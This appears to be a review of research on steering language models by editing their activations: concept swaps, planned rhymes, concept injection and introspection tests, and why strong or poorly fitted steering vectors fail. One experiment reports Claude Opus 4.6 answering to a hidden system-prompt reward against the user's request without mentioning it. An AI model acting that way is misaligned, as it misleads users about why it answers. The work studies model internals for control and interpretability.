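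A swap can't produce an answer that the model doesn't know, so the success rates for two-step questions partly reflect how capable each model is. Without a swap, Qwen answered 57 of the 90 questions correctly, Ouro 43 and Huginn 25. Qwen's success rate of 52% (47 swaps) therefore seems to understate how well swapping works in that model. Huginn's five successful swaps are few even for a model that answered only 25 questions correctly.

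Huginn was the best of the three at naming and the worst at two-step questions. A high success rate at changing the word a model is about to output is therefore a poor predictor of whether a swap will redirect its reasoning.

The looped models also showed the same differences between kinds of concept as Claude. Countries were the easiest to swap on both models, with 33 successes in 48 trials on Ouro and 12 on Huginn, while swapping number words never worked on either. Doubling the strength had helped on Claude, but it reduced successful swaps from 73 of 192 to 14 on Ouro and from 25 to 2 on Huginn.

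Ouro's later loops can also undo a swap. Repeating the edit in loops two, three and four produced the 38% success rate in the table, while editing only loop two worked 21% of the time. In the failed loop-two trials, the predicted answer typically rose to about seventh place by the end of that loop, then fell to about 44th by the end of the last one, while the original answer returned to first. Wang and Reid conclude that the later loops work out the original concept again from the text. Editing only the last loop worked 25% of the time. By then the original answer was already in first place, and the edit was usually too weak to displace it.

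### Changing a planned rhyme

A model writing a rhyming couplet has to choose words that lead up to the rhyme before it reaches the rhyme. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 Anthropic study, examined this in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, which estimate how strongly each internal feature affects an output. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the study found that by the end of a first line ending in "grab it", the model was already representing possible rhymes for the second line, such as "rabbit". Later researchers have changed planned rhymes like these, either by swapping J-lens directions or by editing descriptions from a natural language autoencoder.

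In the J-lens example, the first line of a couplet was "The soldier marched into the night,". At the start of the second line, the J-lens showed "fight", and the model ended the line with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme changed too, so the planned rhyme was influencing the words leading up to it. This is a single example, without a success rate.

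Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in Claude Opus 4.6 and succeeded about half the time. Removing the old rhyme was easier than inserting the new one. Once the push was at least half as long as the activation, "rabbit" no longer appeared as the rhyme. "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, about equally often, but together they ended fewer than 80% of the completions. Some of the other completions were partly incoherent. One compared the hunger of the first line's hero to "that of a mouse", then added in brackets that the humour was intentional.

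The researchers suggest several reasons for the mixed result. They edited one layer at one token, but the plan may matter most at another layer or be spread across several tokens. The reconstruction of the edited description is also imperfect. A comparison with the older model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, suggests that the layer matters. Replacing the whole activation with the reconstruction of the edited description, instead of adding the difference between two reconstructions, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same method consistently produced "mouse" on Haiku, where the researchers could use the layer at which the 2025 study had found the planning.

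### Changing which answer the model expects to be rewarded

The edited description for the rhyme contained the word "mouse", so the resulting vector may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried an edit that doesn't name the desired output. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, but in the system prompt, the instructions that come before the user's request, they wrote that even numbers earn a reward of 0.2. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, whereas it always gave an odd number without the system prompt.

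Descriptions from the autoencoder did mention the reward. The researchers took five descriptions of the token that closes the reward rule, changed "reward" to "penalty" in each, and averaged the resulting vectors. They added the average at that token only, recorded the model's answer, and repeated the procedure ten times with new descriptions. The edit made odd answers much more common and had a larger effect than a random vector. Every answer was still a number, so the edit did not cause the kind of breakdown seen in some of the couplets.

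The result supports the idea that the description captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the model's preference for even numbers was fragile. It varied with the size of the promised reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface. Such an unstable behaviour is probably easier to change than most, so the comparison with a random vector is essential.

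### Planting a thought and asking about it

Researchers can also add a concept unrelated to the text and test whether the model detects it. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced this test, called concept injection, in late 2025. Researchers tell the model that they may have planted a thought in its activations, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about. The model passes only if it reports an injection and names the right concept.

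The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did this in about 20% of trials, according to the news report *LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes*. When researchers asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded in 42% of trials. The effect disappeared if the researchers injected the concept at too early or too late a layer. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the true false-alarm rate could be up to about 3%, still far below 20%. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) concludes that the models have some awareness of their internal states but calls it "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

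J-lens directions gave a higher rate in an easier version of the test. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while the model read the user's message, began the model's reply with a statement that it had detected a thought, and looked at which word came next. The most likely word was "elephant" without an injection, but with one, the model named the injected concept in a majority of trials across 100 concepts. It didn't write "lightning" earlier in the reply, so the injection did more than push the word into the output wherever it could. But because the reply already claimed a detection, this version tests only whether the model can name the thought, not whether it would have noticed one.

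On open models, planting a new concept was much harder than replacing an existing one. None of the 97 concepts injected into Huginn appeared among its 100 most likely words, although it reached 98% in the naming test. Qwen's best result was 173rd place. Only Ouro succeeded, ranking the injected concept first 31% of the time. Wang and Reid note that Ouro was also the only model explicitly rewarded in training for correct predictions at the end of every loop, which may have made its internal states easier to put into words. But they tested only one model of each type, and the models also differ in size and many other aspects of training.

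Even a correct report may not show that a model is observing its own activations. An injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question, or disturb it in a way it can't distinguish from an odd prompt. Trials without an injection can't rule out either explanation, because nothing disturbs the model. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested the second explanation and found that models could not reliably distinguish tampered activations from manipulated inputs. The models' correct reports may therefore come from a general ability to detect that something is unusual.

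In *LLM Introspection* (December 2026), Shiller reviewed a year of this research and reran existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. For example, some models deny having mental states because of how they identify themselves as AI, which affects their answers whether or not they can detect an injection. Shiller does not consider the question settled, because outside researchers can't examine the activations of the most promising models. But since open models can produce similar results without true introspection, Shiller argues that it is up to researchers with access to the leading models to show that those models are different.

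## Why does a stronger push end in nonsense or in a different behaviour?

Doubling the strength of a swap made it work more often on Claude and much less often on the looped models. Ordinary steering vectors also work only within a limited range of strengths. Below that range they have no visible effect, and above it the answer becomes incoherent. Researchers have proposed several mutually compatible mechanisms, some with much better evidence than others.

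### Two curves behind the success rate

In Fan and colleagues' data, as the strength α rises, the share of under-steered answers falls steadily and the share of over-steered answers rises steadily. The remaining answers are successful, so the share of successes rises and then falls. The value of α at which it peaks depends on the model, the concept and the prompt. For probe vectors, the useful values of α were over 20 times smaller on Llama 3.2 3B than on the other two models.

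Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, measured the gain and the damage separately. For each prompt they took two written answers, one showing the concept and one showing its opposite, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. If the model gives these answers probabilities P₊ and P₋, then

preference = log(P₊ / P₋),

utility = log((P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)).

Utility is high when the model is likely to write one of the two reviews, and low when most of the probability is on other text, such as gibberish. Suppose steering lowers the probability of the favourable review from 0.2 to 0.09 and that of the other from 0.2 to 0.01 (real answers have far smaller probabilities). Preference rises from 0 to 2.2, because the favourable review is now nine times as likely as the other. Utility falls from −0.4 to −2.2, because both reviews have become less likely.

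On Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose linearly at low strengths, then flattened out. Utility was highest near zero strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined and levelled off. Once preference flattens, a stronger push therefore adds little to it and keeps lowering utility. Xu and colleagues got similar curves when they scaled up changes to the model's weights in the same way, so the pattern is not specific to steering vectors. The utility measure probably exaggerates the damage somewhat, since it also falls when the model moves to a good answer worded differently from both samples.

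### Small pushes that later layers absorb

A weak push can fail because it changes the probabilities too little. If the log-odds of showing a concept rise from −5 to −3, the probability rises from 0.7% to 4.7%, and most answers still won't show it.

Later layers can also cancel part of the push. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) added a vector at one layer and compared the activations at every later layer with those from an unmodified run. The two sets of activations grew more alike from layer to layer, and the difference between them along the added vector shrank exponentially. The growing similarity could arise simply because later layers add so much of their own output that the vector matters less. But that wouldn't shrink the difference along the vector, so later layers must have written something that partly cancelled it.

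Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured how big a push has to be before its effect persists to the later layers. In six open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, they rotated an activation at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, kept its length the same, and recorded how far the activation near the end of the model moved. It hardly moved at small angles but moved a lot at larger ones. Researchers call the range of small angles with little effect an activation plateau.

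One theory of why plateaus exist starts from superposition. A network that computes with crowded concepts has to suppress the interference between them while letting real signals through. If so, a push along one concept's direction should get off the plateau more easily than a push along a mixture of two. To test this, the researchers pushed along two directions at once. Let a and b be the amounts of each, in units of the amount that ends the plateau by itself. They fitted the combinations that just end the plateau to

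|a|^p + |b|^p = 1.

An even mixture needs the same total length as a pure push if p is 2, and a greater length if p is larger. The average p was 2.4 for difference-of-means vectors and 2.3 for sparse autoencoder features. It was about 2.0 for random directions and for differences between randomly paired texts, which resemble difference-of-means vectors except in meaning.

The difference is consistent but small. At p = 2.4, an even mixture has to be only 6% longer than a pure push. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also suggest two other explanations for plateaus. The model could have learned a general robustness in training, or its layers could be returning any slightly unusual activation to the usual range without treating concept directions specially.

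The plateaus seem to conflict with Xu and colleagues' finding that preference rises in a straight line from the start. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Plateaus are stronger when more layers lie between the push and the measurement, and Xu and colleagues steered near the middle of their models instead of at layer 2.

### How a long vector crowds out the rest

Most models rescale the activation to a standard length before each part of a layer reads the residual stream, and again before computing the final token scores. A long steering vector therefore shrinks everything else in the rescaled activation. For example, adding a push of length α at right angles to an activation of length 10 gives a new length of √(100 + α²). After rescaling to length 1, the original activation's component has length 10/√(100 + α²) and the push's component has length α/√(100 + α²).

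| Length of push | New length | Original's share | Push's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 11.2 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 14.1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 40 | 41.2 | 0.24 | 0.97 |

The two shares measure how far the rescaled vector extends along the original activation and along the push, so their squares add up to 1. As α grows, the push's share rises almost proportionally at first and then levels off near 1, while the original activation's share falls from 1. Xu and colleagues found the same shapes for preference and utility.

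The original activation contains everything the model has computed about the prompt, so at the bottom of the table the later layers receive nearly the same input whatever the user asked. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect in preliminary tests. When an activation was very long, a block of layers added roughly the same vector to it each time, so those layers couldn't respond to the prompt.

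Researchers usually steer at much lower strengths, where rescaling looks too mild to explain the damage. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) tested strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 of the typical activation length for each sparse autoencoder feature and kept the highest that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. Even at 0.75, a push at right angles to the original activation leaves the original with a share of 0.80. For the Llama model with the Eiffel Tower features, the narrow usable range was around half the activation's length, where the original's share is 0.89. If answers can break down while the original still dominates, then where the push takes the activation must also matter.

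### Activations unlike any from training

The later layers learned to process the activations that real text produces. Xu and colleagues assume that these lie on or near a thin, possibly curved surface within the latent space, called a manifold, and that the rest of the model works reliably only close to it. They describe the loss of reliability as

D(α) = (1 + (α − α₀)² / L)^(−q),

where α₀ is a strength at which the steered activation meets the surface, and L and q determine how quickly reliability falls on either side. In their model, utility is a constant multiple of D plus another constant. Preference is a straight line in α multiplied by D, plus a constant. With separate values of α₀, L and q for positive and negative strengths, these formulas account for over 95% of the variation in most of the measured curves.

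The good fit is weaker evidence for the manifold than it seems. Xu and colleagues assumed the surface rather than measuring it, and a formula with this many adjustable numbers can fit many smooth curves. Rescaling gives a special case of the same formula, since D equals the original activation's share in the table above when α₀ = 0, L = 100 and q = ½. A good fit therefore can't show whether utility falls because the activation has left the surface or because the push has reduced the original activation's share.

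Comparing different routes between the same two points is a better test. Earlier work found that models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has radius 1, a straight line from Monday to Thursday passes 0.22 from the centre, where there is no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compared straight and curved routes on questions such as what day is four days after Monday. Steering along a curve fitted to real activations moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line produced mixtures of answers far from those the model gives without steering. *Curveball Steering* (2026) also reports that curved steering is most effective where the surface on which the activations lie curves strongly. These results are good evidence for curved steering of concepts with an obvious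 curved arrangement, but sarcasm or formality may have no such arrangement.

Finlayson and colleagues tested whether layers treat real and made-up activations differently. They ran a circle of activations of equal length through several layers and checked where neighbouring points moved apart. Points around a real activation stayed relatively close together, and the researchers call this region a basin. Points between two real activations moved apart, forming a ridge.

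Pairs of made-up activations with the same average and covariance as real ones usually had no ridge between them. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from made-up pairs with a score of at least 0.94 on every model, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. So layers can process an activation differently from a real one even when its overall statistics are normal. After more layers, the made-up activations began to behave like real ones, which fits the evidence that layers absorb small disturbances.

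On this account, steering works by pushing an activation over a ridge into another basin, and it fails if the push falls short or goes too far. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a vector for steering from English to Chinese, counting how often the most likely next token was Chinese. They compared the best fixed strength with a strength chosen for each token so that the activation landed at the lowest point of the next basin. Choosing the strength for each token raised the share of Chinese tokens from 68.1% to 69.1% on Wikipedia text and from 74.8% to 77.9% on other web text. These gains fit the account but are small, and checking whether one token is Chinese doesn't show whether a whole answer would make sense. Some activations, mostly in the middle of a word, didn't lead to a Chinese token at any strength.

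### One odd token leads to another

A language model predicts each word from the text so far, including its own output, so one strange word can lead to more. Suppose a vector makes "yoga" more likely and the word appears once too often. That repetition makes another "yoga" more likely, and the researchers are still adding the vector at every token. This would explain why over-steered answers often end in a row of emojis or a repeated phrase.

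Finlayson and colleagues showed that a brief push can have lasting effects. They asked Llama 3 8B why the sky is blue and steered only the first token of its reply towards refusal. The model refused, and its activations at the later, unsteered tokens also lay in the refusal basin. The effect could have persisted through the generated text, through later tokens' direct attention to the altered activation, or through both.

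Models also get stuck in loops without steering. The small model Qwen3.5-0.8B did so on maths problems, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved Qwen's results by editing Qwen's weights. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, showed that the edit amounts to steering. Astra had built a direction from pairs of short texts with and without repetition, and its edit pushes activations along that direction by an amount that depends on the activation. If looping has its own direction, a strong steering vector that happens to overlap with it could start a loop directly. One way to separate this from feedback through the text the model has already written would be to stop steering once a loop has begun and see whether the model recovers.

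### Nonsense with a pattern

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that vectors of the same length can produce different sorts of nonsense, which suggests that too much strength does more than scramble the activations. In Qwen3-1.7B, they chose three features, labelled as philosophy of mind, AI self-disclaimers (such as "I don't have personal thoughts") and wonder at the cosmos. When they turned down any one of these at moderate strength, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they turned down all three at that strength, some answers kept the layout of a recipe but had placeholders for content, such as "Primary Ingredient: Tomato Vc. 100+".

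These placeholders appeared in 7 of 72 answers. For comparison, the researchers steered with 50 random directions, at a strength that changed the activations by about the same amount. In both cases, the steered activation was about 1.5 times as long as the original, whose share after rescaling was 0.64. The random directions produced placeholders in only 6 of 2,400 answers. Turning down the philosophy feature alone, strongly enough to match the other interventions, produced them in 1 of 90.

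To test whether turning down any three features would have the same effect, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried five other sets of three, matched for total length, and got no placeholders in 360 answers. But with these sets, between 8% and 54% of answers broke down in more ordinary ways, such as repeating one word, compared with 4% for the original three features. The random directions reduced the variety of the model's vocabulary by about a third.

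Crowding out can't explain these differences, because the original's share was the same. The evidence is only seven answers, four of them recipes, but the gap was larger in Gemma 2 2B. Turning up three features together ruined 58% of its answers to everyday how-to requests, including a recipe for "Humans-I-Can-Handle-Humans Tomato Soup", while random directions of the same length ruined 1.7%.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suggest that each feature supplies some of an answer's content, and that the model can still answer without one of them but not without all three. It is odd that a recipe would depend on features for philosophy and wonder, and the evidence for the pattern is stronger than the evidence for this explanation.

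Random damage can also produce patterned errors. In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026), researchers disturbed the layers of a 40-layer model with noise while it named pictures. Noise in the early layers mostly resulted in no answer, noise in the middle-to-upper layers often produced a wrong word with a related meaning, and strong noise in the late layers produced invented words. So patterned errors are not enough to show that a steering direction is meaningful. The steering-grids study provides better evidence because it compared particular features with random directions at the same layer.

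Changing the strength can also produce a different behaviour in fluent text. Gemma has a feature labelled as AI self-disclaimers combined with comparisons to humans. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen turned it down by about a quarter of the typical activation length, disclaimers fell from 97% of answers to 61%, as the label would suggest, but the model also spoke as "we" in every answer, up from 6%. About nine in ten answers were free of repetitive wording. On Qwen, turning up the self-disclaimer feature replaced many disclaimers with musings about contemplation, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of repetition. The researchers screened the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other switch that left the text coherent, partly because strengths high enough to change the style had usually already damaged the text.

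### One vector for four tasks

Hewitt (2026) set out to create such switches deliberately. In the first experiment in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gradient descent found one vector v and four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steers the model towards only the first of four tasks, adding α₂v towards only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is writing an answer that a judge model rates as negative in sentiment. The training made the wanted answers more likely, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions too much.

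This contradicts "Intensity as Scaling", the half of Olah's definition under which a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept. Hewitt's second experiment contradicts the other half, "Composition as Addition", because it produced two vectors that each steer well towards their own task but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

Hewitt concludes that interpretability and safety researchers should not rely on the linear representation hypothesis. He accepts that models have a surprising amount of linear structure, that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. But he thinks this is too weak to support intuitions about what an intervention will do. He argues that researchers should expect the network to process any intervention in a complicated way, test each intervention rigorously, and use whatever works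 best for controlling and monitoring models.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Gradient descent may have found vectors that exploit quirks of the network, represent no concept and would never arise from real text. Hewitt sees no reason to consider difference-of-means vectors or sparse autoencoder features more natural, since averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are also odd, and trained vectors steer better, with less loss of quality and fewer side effects. He grants that a precise definition of naturalness may rule out his counterexamples, and he invites anyone who thinks the distinction matters to state one and show that it does.

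Shukla's *Behavior Is Not Representation* gives some support for this reply. Shukla broke down vectors from four steering methods, covering 950 concepts on Gemma 2 2B, into sparse autoencoder features. The feature for the intended concept was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases. Vectors from other methods evidently don't match the dictionary either, although inaccurate feature labels could explain part of the mismatch.

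Hewitt's point that trained vectors steer better is less convincing, because a vector can steer well even if the model doesn't use it. His second result is also possible in a model that does represent combinations by addition. Suppose a behaviour appears only when the activation contains more than 8 units of it, which is roughly what a plateau would cause. Suppose also that one vector contains 10 units of behaviour A, −10 of B and 6 of C, and another contains −10 of A, 10 of B and 6 of C. Adding the first vector alone produces only A, and adding the second alone produces only B. In their sum, A and B cancel, leaving 12 units of C, so adding both produces only C. The concepts have added up as the hypothesis predicts, and the result is surprising only because each vector is named after one behaviour but contains a mixture.

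The experiment with four lengths is harder to explain this way. Lengthening a vector increases everything it contains by the same proportion, so a behaviour that has passed its threshold should persist unless a stronger one displaces it. Finlayson and colleagues' account allows for Hewitt's result, since a straight line can pass through several basins.

Ordinary vectors sometimes combine as the hypothesis predicts. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim steered Gemma 2 9B with difference-of-means vectors as it continued the sentence "The other day I met someone who". With a vector for poverty, the person had no money to buy food. With a vector for femaleness, the person was a woman wearing earrings. With both, the person was a homeless woman with no money. These are single samples at moderate strengths, where the original activation kept a share of at least 0.87, so they don't show whether the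 vectors would still combine under a much stronger push.

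## Why does an intervention do nothing, backfire or change something else?

Researchers have found four main reasons why an intervention can fail even when it is weak enough to leave the text coherent. The steering vector may fit the behaviour badly, so it works on some inputs and backfires on others. A feature may detect a concept without making the model write about it. The model may get its answer from information that the edit did not change. Steering towards one behaviour may also change others.

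### Vectors that fit the behaviour badly

A difference-of-means vector is an average of differences between training examples, and it can point in a very different direction from the individual differences. Suppose activations have two entries and there are two pairs of training examples. If the differences within the pairs are (4, 1) and (4, −1), the average is (4, 0), which is 14 degrees from each of them. If the differences are (1, 4) and (1, −4), the average is (1, 0), which is 76 degrees from each.

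Braun tested whether this explains why some behaviours are hard to steer. He used 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour, such as preferring immediate rewards or hiding one's motives to manipulate people. For each behaviour, he built a vector from 250 pairs of examples on Llama 2 7B and measured its effect on 500 other questions. He then calculated what he calls directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the vector. It is 1 if all the differences point the same way as the vector and 0 if they are at right angles to it. In the two-pair example, it is 0.97 for the first set and 0.24 for the second.

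Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer inputs that moved the wrong way. The share of such inputs ranged from 3% to 50% across the datasets. For the six behaviours easiest to steer, it was between 10% and 23%, depending on how Braun wrote the training prompts.

Braun's other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of training examples. He measured how far each activation extends along the vector and calculated

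d′ = (distance between the two group averages) / (typical standard deviation within a group).

d′ is the distance between the average positions of examples with and without the behaviour along the steering vector, divided by the standard deviation. If the averages are 4 apart and the standard deviation is 1, d′ is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. If the standard deviation is 8, d′ is 0.5, and many examples without the behaviour lie further along the vector than examples with it. Behaviours with a higher d′ were also easier to steer.

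The activations for hard-to-steer behaviours might still contain a clean distinction that the average misses. Linear classifiers that Braun trained on the activations separated the two groups with little or no overlap, even for these behaviours. But this is weak evidence, because he checked the separation on the same 1,000 examples he used for training. In 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any 1,000 points, even if their labels are random.

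Braun also tried to improve the vectors by comparing seven types of training prompt, some with instructions to show the behaviour and some with five worked examples. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and the same behaviours tended to be hard for all of them. He concludes that a single direction is too simple to capture some behaviours. According to Braun, *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* had already found that behaviours that are hard to steer on Llama 2 7B also tend to be hard on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The problem therefore seems to lie in the behaviour or in its dataset. We can't tell which from these tests, because every vector for a behaviour came from the same set of questions, and muddled questions would also produce inconsistent differences.

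Vector length may explain part of the link between agreement and effect size. Inconsistent differences partly cancel, so their average is shorter, (1, 0) instead of (4, 0) in the example. Braun added each vector at its natural length, so the hard-to-steer behaviours probably got a weaker push. Length is less likely to explain the inputs that moved the wrong way, because lengthening a short vector usually changes the size of its effect, not its sign.

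Bas and Novak looked for a similar predictor in free text and found none. Across 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation between the separation of the training examples and the average rating of the behaviour in steered answers was −0.045. With only 50 behaviours, this result is compatible with a true correlation of up to about 0.24, but not with a strong one.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. Bas and Novak measured the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples. They didn't divide it by the spread within each group, as d′ does, or check whether the individual differences agree in direction. They also describe the gap once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in how strongly the training texts showed the behaviour, so it is unclear which they used. To measure success, Braun used the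 change that steering caused, while Bas and Novak used the rating after steering, which can be high for a behaviour the model shows anyway. It is therefore still unclear whether directional agreement predicts success in free text.

Another of Bas and Novak's experiments suggests why the size of the gap is a poor guide. As they added training examples, the gap shrank but steering improved. Suppose each example's difference is the sum of a true shift of length 2 and an unrelated random part of length 20. Averaging 10 examples reduces the random part to about 6.3, so the resulting vector has length 6.6 and points mostly in a random direction. Averaging 400 examples reduces the random part to 1, so the vector is only a third as long, at 2.2, but points mostly along the true shift.

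### Features that detect a word without producing it

Steering with a sparse autoencoder's feature can also fail if the feature responds to patterns in the text the model is reading but has little effect on what it writes. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* distinguishes these input features from output features, which affect what the model writes. To tell them apart, the researchers apply the logit lens to a feature's direction, take the 20 top-ranked tokens, and then calculate two scores.

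For the input score, they collect up to 100 sentences in which the feature is strongly active and find the token where it is most active in each. The score is the share of those tokens that are among the feature's 20. For the output score, they give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", turn the feature up a lot, and find which of the 20 tokens now ranks highest among the model's predictions. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

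output score = (1 − r/V) × p with steering − (1 − r/V) × p without steering.

For any likely token, r is tiny compared with V, so the score is close to the rise in the token's probability.

One feature in Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. Turning it up a little had no effect. Turning it up a lot made the model write "school" over and over, with an occasional "primary school", as if it had just read "primary", which "school" naturally follows. A feature for hair has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. At a moderate strength, the model continued "She saw a" with a coherent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess. At a high strength, it only repeated "hair".

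Turning up an input feature can have no effect, or it can make the model write a word that usually follows the intended one. Some of the few features with both high input scores and high output scores also produced such following words. Turning up a feature for "contact" produced text about "lenses", and turning up one for "missions" produced "statement". The researchers checked this on 100–200 word pairs per model, using a small collection of web text to measure how often the two words occur together. Features with high input scores tended to produce words that often occur with the feature's top word, regardless of their output scores.

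The two kinds of feature also occur at different depths. In the first half of the model, most features have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, most have high output scores and input scores near zero. In between, both scores are low. This is a problem for steering, because researchers usually steer near the middle of the model. But the output score only measures the effect on the next token, so it may be low for middle-layer features that change the topic of an answer more gradually.

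Removing features with low output scores raised the average steering success, measured by how often a feature's top 20 tokens appeared in short steered texts. The average rose from 0.5–0.6 appearances per text with no filter to 1.1–1.4 with the strictest filter. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. The test is partly circular, because the filter selects features that make those tokens likely and the test then counts the same tokens.

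AxBench is a fairer test, because a judge model rates whole answers. On Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. The researchers report a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the scores AxBench published for its own runs. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gain was 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. Prompting scored about 1.07 in AxBench's runs. Filtering raises the average by discarding bad features, not by improving any, so someone who wants to steer towards a discarded feature's concept has to find another direction.

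### Answers that take another route

A direction can also represent a concept correctly and still have no effect, because the model is using something else. J-lens swaps provide the clearest evidence. Swapping one country for another usually changed the model's answers to match, but swapping one number word for another never worked. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains much of this variation by how strongly the original concept was present before the swap, measured as the cosine similarity between the activation and the concept's J-lens direction. Countries had the highest similarity and swapped most reliably, while number words had the lowest.

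This is partly because a swap changes the activation less when there is less of the original concept to exchange. But a concept may also be weakly present because the model keeps the information elsewhere. For the number words, the researchers suggest that the model may do arithmetic with small numbers outside the J-space, the part of its activations that a few J-lens directions can reproduce. Or it may represent those numbers in a form that doesn't line up with the directions for the words "three" or "seven". If either is true, a stronger swap of the same directions wouldn't redirect the calculation.

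Swaps have no effect on some tasks. Exchanging "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model reported about a passage but not the language it continued in, and exchanging line lengths changed its reports but not where it broke the lines. The two failures have different causes. In the language test, there was something to swap, but the model didn't use it to write the next sentence. When the model only had to continue the text and break lines in the right place, numbers hardly ever appeared in the J-lens, so there was usually nothing to swap. In one example, numbers appeared at 20 positions once the researchers asked for the length of a line.

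In a similar case, the researchers gave the model a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the J-lens. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. The model needed this information both times but represented it as a word only when the question asked for that word.

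A weakness of the language experiment is that the researchers made the swap only at the question's tokens and left the passage unchanged. The model could have continued in Spanish by attending directly to the Spanish words in the passage. That would still bypass the edit, but in a simpler way than using a separate internal label for the language.

Removing much of the J-space at once had a similarly selective effect. The researchers deleted the ten strongest J-lens directions at each token across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. The model could still write fluently and recall simple facts, but it got worse at reasoning that takes several internal steps. Edits to these directions are therefore more likely to change reports and reasoning than routine text.

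Another problem is that a vector built from examples can lie mostly outside the J-space. In one experiment, researchers built concept vectors without using the J-lens, split each into its J-space component and the remainder, and swapped each part separately. When the model had to name an item from a category, swaps along the J-space component put the new item in the top five in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The swaps were equally large in both cases, although the remainder accounts for about 93% of a typical vector's variance.

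On two-step questions, the J-space component of the steering vector changed the answer in 61% of trials, and the remainder did so in 28%. When the researchers held the J-space amounts of the original concept at their normal values, the remainder's rate fell to 6%. Apparently, the remainder had worked mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. So most of a steering vector's length can be nearly useless for a task, even if all of it reflects the concept.

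### Information that a probe can read but steering cannot change

Even when a probe can read something from an activation, pushing the activation along the direction that should change it can fail. Two studies from 2026 found such failures for an agent's choice of action and for a model's understanding of geometry.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b move around a grid drawn in text. It had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step, it reasoned in writing and then chose one of four directions. Using its activations from before it began reasoning, probes correctly predicted in every case whether it had the key, and usually predicted its position to within one square. But the model didn't always act on such information. In three cases, it correctly answered that a wall blocked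 the way and still chose to walk into it.

The researchers measure this kind of failure with the belief-action gap:

gap = (expected value of the best action) − (expected value of the chosen action).

They calculate both expectations from the model's estimated belief about where it is and from values they infer from its choices. Reasoning reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27. Probes read the model's exact position less accurately after reasoning, so the better decisions didn't come from a position that was easier to read. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the values inferred for the period before reasoning predicted only 29% of the model's actions, while guessing among four directions would get 25%.

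They then tried to change the chosen action by editing the last 12 tokens of the reasoning. From these tokens, a probe could predict how decided the model was, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Adding a vector for a particular direction produced the intended move in only 3.6% of cases, the same as a random vector. Replacing a few dimensions of the activations with those from another decision never worked. At the best layer, replacing the full activations at all 12 tokens worked in 20.8% of cases.

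Editing the text was far more effective. The researchers added a sentence to the model's reasoning saying that its second choice was correct. The model switched to that choice in every case where it had given its eventual action a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases even where that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

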